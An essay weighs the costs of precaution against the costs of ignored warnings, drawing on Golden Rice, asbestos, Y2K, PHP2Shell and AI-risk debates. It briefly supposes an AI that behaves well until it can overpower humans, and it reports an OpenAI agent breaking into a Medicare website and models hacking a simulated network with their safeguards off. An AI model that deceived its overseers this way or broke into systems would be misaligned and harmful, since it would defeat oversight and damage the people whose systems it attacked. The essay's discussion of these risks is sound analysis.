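Golden Rice is the usual example of a new technology that caution kept from people who needed it. Researchers inserted genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Opponents of genetically modified crops have fought the rice since its invention.

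*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated the health India lost through a ten-year delay in growing Golden Rice, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, through either early death or several years of illness. Vitamin A deficiency caused about 2.3 million DALYs a year in India. Under the pessimistic scenario of an earlier forecast, Golden Rice would have prevented about 204,000 of them, or 9%. Assuming that farmers could have started growing it in 2002, Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that the delay added about 2.04 million DALYs over ten years, or 1.42 million with later years discounted at 3% a year.

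The often-repeated figure of 1.4 million is therefore a forecast of healthy years lost. A Genetic Literacy Project headline (2014) reported it as 1.4 million lives, although the article itself quotes the study correctly. About 71,600 Indian children a year were dying from the deficiency. If the rice had cut those deaths by the same 9%, the ten-year delay would have caused roughly 64,000 deaths, less than a twentieth of the number in the headline.

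Wesseler and Zilberman also compared the dollar value of introducing the rice in 2002 with that of waiting. Valuing a DALY at $500, they estimated that introducing it was worth $2.76 billion to India after expenses. They valued waiting at only $1.07 billion, assuming that it would take ten years on average to find out whether the government's fears were justified and that there was a 50% chance they were not. On these figures, a government would wait only if it thought the rice might do at least $1.7 billion of harm, the difference between the two values. Spread over ten years, that is $199 million a year.

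Wesseler and Zilberman inferred that figure from the delay, assuming that India was holding back a finished product because of such fears. The inference fails if the rice wasn't ready in 2002, because India would have had no finished product to hold back.

The main dispute is whether golden rice was ready. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* describes the rice as finished apart from regulatory approval. But the first version, from 1999, contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, compared with up to 35 in later versions, and breeders still had to cross the new genes into the varieties farmers grow. Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone point out that the rice yielded less than ordinary varieties in later field trials in the Philippines.

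Wesseler and Zilberman replied to their critics in *Golden Rice* (2016), defending the 2002 date as the one experienced breeders had expected at the time. They also argued that regulation had caused some of the technical problems. Regulators assess each insertion of new genes separately, which is expensive. The developers therefore committed to one insertion and bred it slowly into local varieties, although testing several at once would have given them a better chance of finding a good one.

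This is plausible, and it means that caution and technical difficulty are not entirely separate explanations. But it doesn't justify blaming caution for all ten years that Wesseler and Zilberman counted. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors and a fierce critic of the rules, estimated that they delayed it by up to ten years. The science writer Ed Regis, whom Human Progress quotes, says the final version took 20 years. If it would have taken ten years from the 1999 prototype without the rules, it would have been ready in about 2009, and caution would be responsible for only three of Wesseler and Zilberman's ten years.

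Other critics say that India could have supplied vitamin A in other ways. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that the Philippines reduced vitamin A deficiency without golden rice, but reply that the deficiency persists in South Asia and that the alternatives are likely to cost more. Greenpeace has called the rice a failure because it had no effect on the deficiency in almost 20 years. Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity* calls this complaint odd because Greenpeace campaigned against the rice's use.

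Each year of delay in introducing a working Golden Rice probably did serious harm, and there is no comparable evidence that the rice would have hurt anyone. It is much less certain how many years of delay caution caused and how large the annual benefit would have been. The estimated benefit is several times larger in the optimistic scenario than in the pessimistic one.

### Warnings that came early and went unheeded

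The best-known collection on the costs of ignored warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume contains 14 histories of hazards to workers, the public or the environment. Its editors asked each author when the first credible warning came and what regulators and others did about it, according to *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the cases together.

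A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. The agency's history cites a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have prevented about 34,000 cases of disease and death if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to a cancer called mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

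When American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, workers making the additive died of lead poisoning, and public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison everyone else. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical adviser, argued that companies should be free to sell leaded petrol until somebody proved that it harmed the public. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021, long after researchers had shown that lead damages children's brains.

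Governments moved faster on the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists published the warning in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to restrict the chemicals, while scientists were still working out how they damaged the ozone layer.

These histories show that waiting for proof can do enormous harm, and that critics of a product can be right decades before they can prove it. But the agency chose hazards already known to be real, so the histories don't show how often early warnings are right. Anyone who searches backwards from a disaster will nearly always find an early warning. To learn whether governments should have acted on warnings like the factory inspector's, a historian would have to count how many of the equally credible warnings made in 1898 were correct.

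How many warnings have to be correct depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a correct warning saves 34,000 people, as in the Dutch estimate, and that acting on a false one causes 50 deaths through lost benefits. Acting on every warning then saves lives overall if more than about one in 680 is correct. If acting on a false warning causes 5,000 deaths, more than about one in eight has to be correct. The agency's cases help estimate the lives saved by acting on correct warnings, and studies like those of Germany and Golden Rice help estimate the deaths caused by acting on false ones. Neither shows what share of warnings are correct.

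### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The agency's editors knew that their first volume contained only missed dangers. They invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found these by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts.

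They counted a case as genuine only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later science showed with at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and finally on journal articles. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
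|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| **"The jury is still out"** | 32 | Mobile phones |
| **Alarm without regulation** | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| **Critics looked at only one of several risks** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **The precaution had risks of its own** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **Genuine false alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

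The other three genuine false alarms were food irradiation, a crop disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu. In 1976 the American government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a flu strain that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The epidemic never came, and some of the about 40 million people who got the vaccine developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths.

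Even that decision may have been right given what people knew at the time. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans. If there was a 1% chance of another like it, and the vaccine would have prevented half the deaths, the programme could be expected to save about 165 lives. Corn blight and swine flu are also poor examples for the anti-caution argument, because the precautions were to plant extra corn and vaccinate people. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved regulators restricting a product.

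Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for classifying very uncertain risks as real. Cox objected that the review treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as proven causes. It also counted a company's contamination of its own product as a reason to call a risk real, without evidence that the contamination could have hurt anyone. Cox argued that a reviewer using such criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many.

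The treatment of uncertain cases also keeps the count of false alarms low. Alarms that nobody has confirmed or refuted go into the category "the jury is still out", which contains 32 risks, compared with four genuine false alarms. If half of those 32 risks turn out not to exist, and regulators acted on them, the number of false alarms would rise to 20. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they are confident that the number would stay small.

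A more basic problem is that Hansen and Tickner asked whether the danger was real, while the anti-caution argument is about whether the precaution did more harm than good. A regulator can guard against a real danger and still do net harm, as Germany probably did. Hansen and Tickner removed nuclear power from the list of false alarms because reactors also raise concerns about waste and expense, but coal burned in place of nuclear power kills people whatever the reason for avoiding reactors. They also set aside six cases in which the precaution had risks of its own, and these are among the most likely to have done net harm. With nitrites, regulators noticed the precaution's risk in time. A ban would have removed a suspected cause of cancer but exposed people to botulism, so they lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that made nitrites safer.

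The list includes genetically modified organisms as an unresolved case, attributed to critics of regulation. Wesseler and Zilberman cite extensive reviews that found no harm to human health. They therefore count caution about the crops as a mistake that led to the loss of more than a million years of healthy life in India, while the list doesn't count it as a mistake.

The 88 cases came largely from a handful of books and articles by people who thought society worried too much, so four out of 88 is also not the rate of false alarms among precautions. It is better evidence about those writers' judgment than about regulators'. The review damages the writers' credibility considerably, because they had called acid rain, ozone depletion and second-hand smoke overblown, and the science went against them. Their errors are a good reason to check the entries in any long list of past scares offered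 as evidence against caution.

Each side also attributes the other's position to self-interest. Wesseler and Zilberman cite the argument that opposing genetically modified crops helps environmental groups raise money. Hansen and Tickner suspect that industry complains of overregulation as a deliberate strategy, and cite leaked documents as evidence. Both may be right about some of their opponents, but self-interested people can still be right about whether a particular rule saved lives.

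### Why there is no general rate

Critics of caution mostly collect examples of precautions that did harm, and the European agency collected examples of dangers that nobody had guarded against in time. Hardly anyone collects examples of precautions that worked, because no disaster draws attention to them, and nobody could list all the innovations that went ahead without trouble. Combining the collections wouldn't show what share of precautions do net harm, because nobody knows what fraction of each kind of case has been found.

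A Human Progress article generalizes from Fukushima and Golden Rice to the claim that stopping experimentation is almost never good for people. It also concedes that, for precaution as a whole, "it is impossible to know how many lives are lost". That is correct, and it is equally impossible to know how many lives are saved. Hansen and Tickner overreach in the other direction when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced.

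Any total would depend heavily on whether it included the worst mistakes of each kind, because a few very large cases would dominate it. At the working paper's rate of 1,100 deaths a year, the German phase-out would take about 31 years to harm as many people as the Dutch delay in banning asbestos, even though the Netherlands has about a fifth of Germany's population. A single decision to hold back a very valuable technology could in turn do more harm than the asbestos delay.

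Researchers can at least draw a fair sample of risks. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, listed almost 3,000 risks, picked 100 at random, and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. A later book by some of the same researchers, summarised in Fabry and Garbasso's *The Reality of Precaution* (2014), concludes, much as Sunstein did, that both regions are selective in their caution.

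But Hammitt and colleagues measured only how strict the rules were. Finding out whether the rules did good would require estimating the consequences of each one about as carefully as Jarvis and colleagues did for the German reactors. That estimate required hourly records from a country's power plants for a single decision, and similar data probably don't exist for most of the 100 risks.

Even without a general rate, the individual cases help identify which precautions tend to go wrong. In Germany and Japan, governments gave up a large source of power and people turned to a substitute whose dangers were already known. Companies exposed millions of people to asbestos and leaded petrol, whose worst effects took years to appear, so much of the damage was done before there was proof. Officials could have seen most of this when they made their decisions. An official considering a new rule can ask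 what people will use instead, and how many will already have been exposed by the time the harm appears.

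## Warnings that have not come true so far

Nobody can say how often caution does net harm, but critics also use past warnings more simply, to decide how seriously to take the next one. Plato has Socrates warn that writing would weaken people's memories. Some Victorians feared that the speed and jolting of trains would drive passengers mad. In the twentieth century, experts predicted mass starvation from overpopulation, and later chaos when computer clocks reached the year 2000. More recently, people have warned about one AI model after another. Life went on after each of these warnings, and critics argue from that record.

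1. People have often warned that something new would bring disaster.
2. Nearly all of those warnings were wrong.
3. People who warn about AI reason in much the same way.
4. So their warnings deserve little weight.

This kind of reasoning is generally sound, since people are right to stop listening to a forecaster who is always wrong. But step 2 requires a fair list of warnings, and many of the alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner checked were real dangers. Step 3 requires the old and new warnings to be alike in more than tone.

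### Ehrlich and Yudkowsky

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* began by declaring the battle to feed humanity over, and he also said the end would come within 15 years. The world had 3.5 billion people then and has more than eight billion now. The famines he predicted never came, because farming became much more productive. Pessimists Archive blames ideas like his for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

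Ehrlich was badly wrong despite his scientific training, influential supporters and detailed argument, which is a good reason not to be impressed by how sure Yudkowsky sounds. But Ehrlich gave dates for his predictions, and events proved him wrong. Nothing has happened yet that refutes Yudkowsky, so Pessimists Archive has to argue that his predictions will fail too.

Pessimists Archive also disputes Yudkowsky's comparison of people fighting a superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing against a chess engine. It argues that, unlike the real world, chess has fixed rules and lets a computer practise against itself millions of times. This is a sensible objection, though weaker now than in 2023, because AI has since become good at many messier tasks. The objection is about AI itself and does not depend on whether earlier warnings, such as Ehrlich's, came true.

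### The doctor's warnings

Alexander replied to the argument from past warnings, which he called the "generalized anti-caution argument", in his 2024 essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. In his example, a patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud who has been wrong three times, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concluded that if something is going to happen eventually, saying that it might happen now is not a failed prediction.

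Whether the patient's mockery is fair depends on how confident the doctor was. If the doctor gave each of the first three doses a 10% chance of being fatal, the patient had a 73% chance of surviving all three, so surviving them does little to discredit the doctor. If the doctor's estimate was 90% per dose, the chance of surviving all three was only one in 1,000, and the patient has good reason to distrust the doctor's judgment.

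The safe doses can even make the next one more worrying. Suppose the drug is certain to be fatal at some dose, and the doctor thinks that dose is equally likely to fall in any of ten ranges. The first range has a 10% chance of containing it. If the patient survives the first three ranges, seven are left, and the chance for the next one is about 14%.

Alexander draws a parallel with the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. He imagines a critic who says that safety advocates worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, and were wrong both times, so nobody need listen to their worries about 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act does use 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for extra duties, but regulators set such a threshold to decide where to start checking, without predicting that the first model above it will cause a disaster.

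Critics of the essay objected that the example assumes what Alexander needs to prove. Every drug is fatal at some dose, but nobody has shown that AI becomes catastrophic at some amount of computation. The objection is fair, but the example still works with a weaker assumption. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that no dangerous level exists and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten steps. After three safe steps, the chance that a dangerous level exists falls from 50% to 41%, but the chance that the next step is the dangerous one rises from 5% to about 6%. That second chance would fall instead if the person had considered the early steps the most dangerous.

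People may also learn from each AI model how to handle the next. If so, a series of safe models is reassuring, provided that the next model isn't too different from the last.

Alexander had seen the same reasoning in debates about arming Ukraine, where some people argued that because Russia had not started a nuclear war over earlier weapons, it would not start one over the next. That case differs from the doctor's because many of the warnings came from Russia, which gains if others believe them, whereas the doctor gained nothing by frightening the patient. When Russia does not carry out a threat, that is evidence that it was bluffing. Some critics of AI companies think the companies' warnings are closer to Russia's, because describing a product as dangerously powerful also advertises it.

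### How much quiet should count

Suppose someone thinks an event has a 99% chance of happening in the next 1,000 days, with every day equally likely, and a 1% chance of never happening. Each day without the event is slight evidence that it will never happen. The table shows how the two relevant probabilities change.

| Quiet days so far | Chance that the event will still happen | Chance that it happens the next day |
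|---|---|---|
| **0** | 99% | 0.1% |
| **500** | 98% | 0.2% |
| **900** | 91% | 0.9% |
| **990** | 50% | 5% |
| **999** | 9% | 9% |

At the start, the chance that the event would fall in the last ten of the 1,000 days was 0.99 × 10/1,000, or 0.0099, and the chance that it would never happen was 0.01. After 990 days without the event, only these two possibilities remain, so the odds are about even. Belief that the event will happen barely changes in the first half of the period, and nearly all the change comes at the end. Each day without the event makes it less likely to happen at all but more likely to happen the next day. A sceptic and a worrier can therefore both cite the same 990 days as support.

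The general rule is to multiply the odds that the warning is right by the probability the warner gave to no trouble occurring by now. If the warner expected no trouble yet, that probability is close to one and the odds barely change, but if the warner was nearly sure trouble would have come by now, both the probability and the resulting odds are close to zero.

Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance of nuclear war every year and another thinks the chance is 1%. A listener compares each estimate separately with the theory that nuclear war can't happen, starting at even odds. After five years without nuclear war, the 50% estimate has about a 3% chance of being right, while the 1% estimate still has a 49% chance. It would take about 230 years without nuclear war to reduce the odds of the 1% estimate by a factor of ten.

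Some dangers also grow with time or exposure. Alexander mentions Fidel Castro, whose death people kept predicting until he died at 90. His surviving another year was not evidence that he was immortal, because most people his age survive any given year. If he had reached 150, that would have been very strong evidence of something strange.

The rule also applies to Yudkowsky, who once said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. They are now three or four years old and will start kindergarten in 2027 or 2028. If "a fair chance" meant 50%, their reaching kindergarten should halve the odds that Yudkowsky's view is right. Someone who had given the view even odds should then lower it to 33%, but someone who was 99% sure should lower it only to 98%, so the children reaching kindergarten won't settle the dispute.

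### When a warner should concede

Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, once a supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people admit that their reason for expecting it to end was wrong. At 90, Ehrlich still maintained that he had only got the dates wrong. Pessimists Archive calls on Yudkowsky to name the latest date at which he would admit error, and predicts that he never will.

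People who worry about AI can meet this reasonable demand by saying how likely they think disaster is by various dates, without claiming to know when it will come. Suppose someone forecasts a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe within the next ten years, spread evenly over them, and a 50% chance that it never happens. After five years without a catastrophe, that person should put the remaining chance at 33%, and after nine years at 9%. After ten, the forecast has failed. Anyone who then moves the deadline is making a new forecast and needs a new reason for it.

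*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post addressed to people who worry about AI, proposes that they stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. The post grants that the problem is real but suggests that some of the alarm may come from people's own unacknowledged pain, which would make AI always seem to be getting more dangerous without the danger ever arriving.

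A commenter answered that 2028 is a poor test, because most people who expect powerful AI soon consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and few expected anything terrible by 2028. By the rule for quiet periods, the commenter is right. If a theory gives only a 10% chance of catastrophe before 2028, someone who is 50% confident in the theory should still be 47% confident if 2028 arrives without one.

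Warnings about AI may be better judged by how much AI has improved than by how many years have passed. Most of them are about what AI could do once it is capable enough, so two years of enormous improvement without serious harm would be a stronger test than ten years with hardly any improvement. Someone could say, for example, that once AI can do most of the work of a skilled hacker, disasters should follow within a few years. If they don't, that person should give up the claim.

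Some warnings can be tested before their deadline. A doctor who expects a patient to die of cancer within three months should be able to find the cancer now. Similarly, if a danger should produce smaller incidents first, whether they have occurred is evidence for or against the warning.

### Warnings that prompt the repair

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a warning doesn't affect what happens, but people often act on a warning and remove the danger.

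The usual example is the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 some software would read the year as 1900. Pinker recalls predictions that bank balances would vanish, planes would fall from the sky and missiles would launch on their own. Organisations spent about $100 billion on reprogramming. Pinker was in New Zealand, among the first countries to reach midnight, and nothing happened. The programmers took the credit, but he compares them to someone who sells elephant repellent and claims it works because there are no elephants around. Many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no trouble either.

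The unprepared countries are the best evidence in Pinker's favour, since they show roughly what happened without the precaution. But they weren't a random sample. Some had fewer old computers and so less reason to prepare, and many used software that American companies had written and repaired. Their experience suggests that much of the $100 billion was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that large banks could safely have left their programs alone.

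Engineers could also check for themselves by setting a computer's clock to the last seconds of 1999 and seeing what broke. Some software did have the fault, and a program on Pinker's laptop gave the date as "Jan. 1, 19100". The warning that some programs would miscalculate was correct, but the predictions that planes would fall and missiles would launch were not.

Pinker calls the fear that AI will destroy humanity a 21st-century version of Y2K, but his reasons have little to do with Y2K. He thinks that a designed intelligence would not necessarily want to dominate anyone, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not give it control without testing it. Those claims need their own evidence. Programmers could test for Y2K bugs by setting a computer's clock forward, but nobody can test for an AI takeover that way, so the warning about AI is harder to confirm or dismiss.

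In a more recent and less clear case, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes in October 2026 for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Researchers had used AI to turn the flaws into working attacks. The largest web hosts got the fixes before the public did (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*), and organisations around the world then hurried to install them (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*). Many experts expected a wave of break-ins.

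Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell, but there was no mass exploitation. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the public release. By 26 October, one laboratory's decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Some attacks on another researcher's decoys succeeded, but he had set them up to be easy to exploit.

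The fixes are one explanation for the lack of widespread attacks. Another is that the flaws were hard to exploit, as the German cybersecurity agency had concluded by 22 October (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Whittaker accepts both, crediting the coordinated release but also luck. The fixes can't be the whole explanation, because millions of sites were still vulnerable at the end of October. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers would probably have broken into many of those sites whatever the big hosts had done.

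That doesn't make the warning a false alarm. The security company Trail of Bits had built an attack that its chief executive said could work on ordinary servers, and kept it private. The fixes gave website owners time before criminals could build something similar. Some of the response was still disruptive, since banks in Japan went offline, apparently as a precaution. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

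If people are good at averting real dangers, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence about whether a danger was real. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that people who hear of a real danger avert it nine times out of ten. If no disaster follows, the chance that the danger was real is still 47%. If people avert only one real danger in ten, that chance falls to 9%.

But people who issue warnings can use this explanation to excuse any failed forecast. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes how this could happen with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. If its predictions fail, supporters could say that publishing them changed the outcome, and carry on as before. The post recommends that they decide in advance what evidence they would expect to see if that were true. They could, for instance, look for companies that delayed a model because of a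 warning, or for accidents that a new safety rule contained. If they found no such evidence, they would have no more claim to credit than Pinker's salesman.

### Warnings that were partly right

Some old warnings look foolish mainly because people stopped minding what the warners feared. Socrates was right that people who can write things down memorise less, and few people today can recite long poems. Others predicted that recorded music would end singing at home, and it is now much rarer. Defenders of past doomsayers conclude that the forecasts were often good and that later generations have different values.

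Some warnings have come true, but most have not. Dungeons & Dragons did not turn its players into satanists, and legalising gay marriage did not lead to legal bestiality. Even when the predicted change did come, the thing people blamed may have been more a sign of it than its cause, as when a law changes because attitudes have already shifted.

Some milder warnings about AI may come true and later be remembered as false alarms because people got used to the change. For example, someone who predicts that students who use AI will write worse essays may be right, but if people in 2060 don't care, a historian could list the prediction among the silly panics of the 2020s. This doesn't apply to warnings of extinction, since there would be no survivors to get used to the change.

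### Warnings that nobody could confirm

Nobody would survive to record a warning of extinction that came true. Suppose 1,000 planets each hear that a new technology will kill everyone, and on 300 of them it does. Historians on the other 700 will find that no warning of extinction has ever been right on their planet. If the technology had killed everyone on only one planet, historians on the other 999 would find the same thing. They therefore can't use the absence of past extinctions to tell a 30% danger from a 0.1% danger.

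Someone watching all 1,000 planets would learn a lot from how many survived. Philosophers disagree about whether the inhabitants of one planet can treat their own survival as similar evidence. This dispute doesn't affect most failed warnings. Billions of people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted or the worst disasters predicted for Y2K, so the fact that these didn't happen is evidence against the warnings.

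People can learn from smaller AI accidents, so a long period with very capable AI and no such accidents would be reassuring. But if the main danger is an AI that behaves well until it can overpower humans, there might be no smaller accidents first, and their absence would be much less reassuring.

### GPT-2 and the hacking tests

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. The company at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers mocked this as needless or a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

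The caution explains little of that result, because two other researchers had already published their own full-size copy of GPT-2 in August, and no flood of fake news followed. The warning about GPT-2 was therefore probably a false alarm, but the delay did little harm, since it kept a text generator of limited use from the public for nine months.

OpenAI's warning was more accurate about the kind of danger than about the particular model. Later text generators made spam and impersonation easier, and by 2026 language models could do something much more serious than write fake news.

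On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but not in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports how OpenAI's models did.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
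|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

People who worry about AI can point to how suddenly this ability appeared. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April. Anyone judging the danger by GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors would have seen only failures against networks like Zero Energy, but the next model succeeded every time. This matches the pattern in Alexander's example, except that the change here was a new ability and nobody died.

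They can also point out that forecasters err in both directions, so a list of only the warnings that went too far leaves out the cases where forecasters underestimated AI. The institute's chief executive had expected AI to take much longer to beat the test. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

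Sceptics have good replies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for its predecessor, but it solved none in the top category. Defenders have these tools too, and the researchers who used AI to attack PHP reported the flaws so that others could fix them.

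The sceptics can therefore conclude that ability is not the same as harm, and that people who feared GPT-2 misjudged how soon harm would come. But the failure of warnings about one model doesn't show that warnings about the next will fail. The worriers can't count a test in a simulated network as a predicted disaster that has happened. They should say how long criminals could have such models, without safeguards, before a lack of serious attacks would change their minds. That wait has barely begun, because the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra only in November 2026 and the public version has its safeguards on.

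## Worry as a cause of harm: distraction, despair and self-fulfilling fear

In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argues that worrying about existential risks can do harm even if it never leads to a rule. He rejects the common view that it leads at worst to unnecessary precautions. People have limited money, brainpower and anxiety, he argues, and using these on exotic dangers leaves less for climate change and nuclear war. He also thinks that people who believe humanity is doomed will see no point in making sacrifices to save it, and that a false alarm can provoke a catastrophe of its own.

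In the expected-cost test these harms would add to *C*, so a warning could do net harm even if the precaution it recommends had no drawbacks. But checking whether a warning causes any of the three means finding out what people would have thought and done if they had never heard it.

### Distraction

Pinker gives two reasons why worry can distract people from real dangers. First, time and money spent on far-fetched dangers can't be spent on real ones. Second, people judge small probabilities badly and go by how easily they can picture an event. If they can picture a robot uprising as easily as a nuclear war, they may worry about both equally.

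Critics of the AI industry made a similar complaint in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions. Nature argued in an editorial that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for better AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of risk. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, called such talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy.

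The complaint returned in September 2026, after a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that AI is already doing harm and that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse. Two weeks later Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, described an OpenAI agent's break-in to a Medicare website as the real, mundane kind of AI danger, and argued that the AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse.

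In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with Pinker's idea that people worry about whatever is most vivid.

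The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people indifferent to biased software. But a survey participant can rate every risk as very worrying, while a legislator with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, therefore calls the result evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to research funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

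Swoboda and colleagues examine the institutional claim. They reconstruct it as an argument that talk of existential risk has four effects, which together distract from present harms:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it helps executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves;
- it helps companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws for future AI instead of today's.

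For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but tobacco and energy executives also became prominent, while playing down the dangers of their products. Politicians were still acting on present harms. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other false content in the same period that he vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophes. Public interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, had held steady or grown.

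They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may greatly reduce present harms but do very little to prevent AI takeover. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, though that doesn't make their examples wrong.

The weakness of their case is that attention to present harms could have grown because of ChatGPT, but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI, ten of them about extinction. If public alarm then leads them to publish 130, 25 of them about extinction, the number about everything else rises from 90 to 105, but its share falls from 90% to 81%. Each side can cite the figure that supports it, but neither figure shows how many articles there would have been without the alarm.

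Even if worry about AI does distract people from other dangers, this is harmful only if those dangers deserve the attention more. The blogger Zach Freitas-Groff replied to Pinker's book in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018). He accepts the worry about limited resources but says it begs the question, because AI deserves resources if and only if it is a serious risk. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could equally complain that articles about plagiarism distract from extinction. The complaint about distraction depends on the assumption that extinction is a minor risk, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

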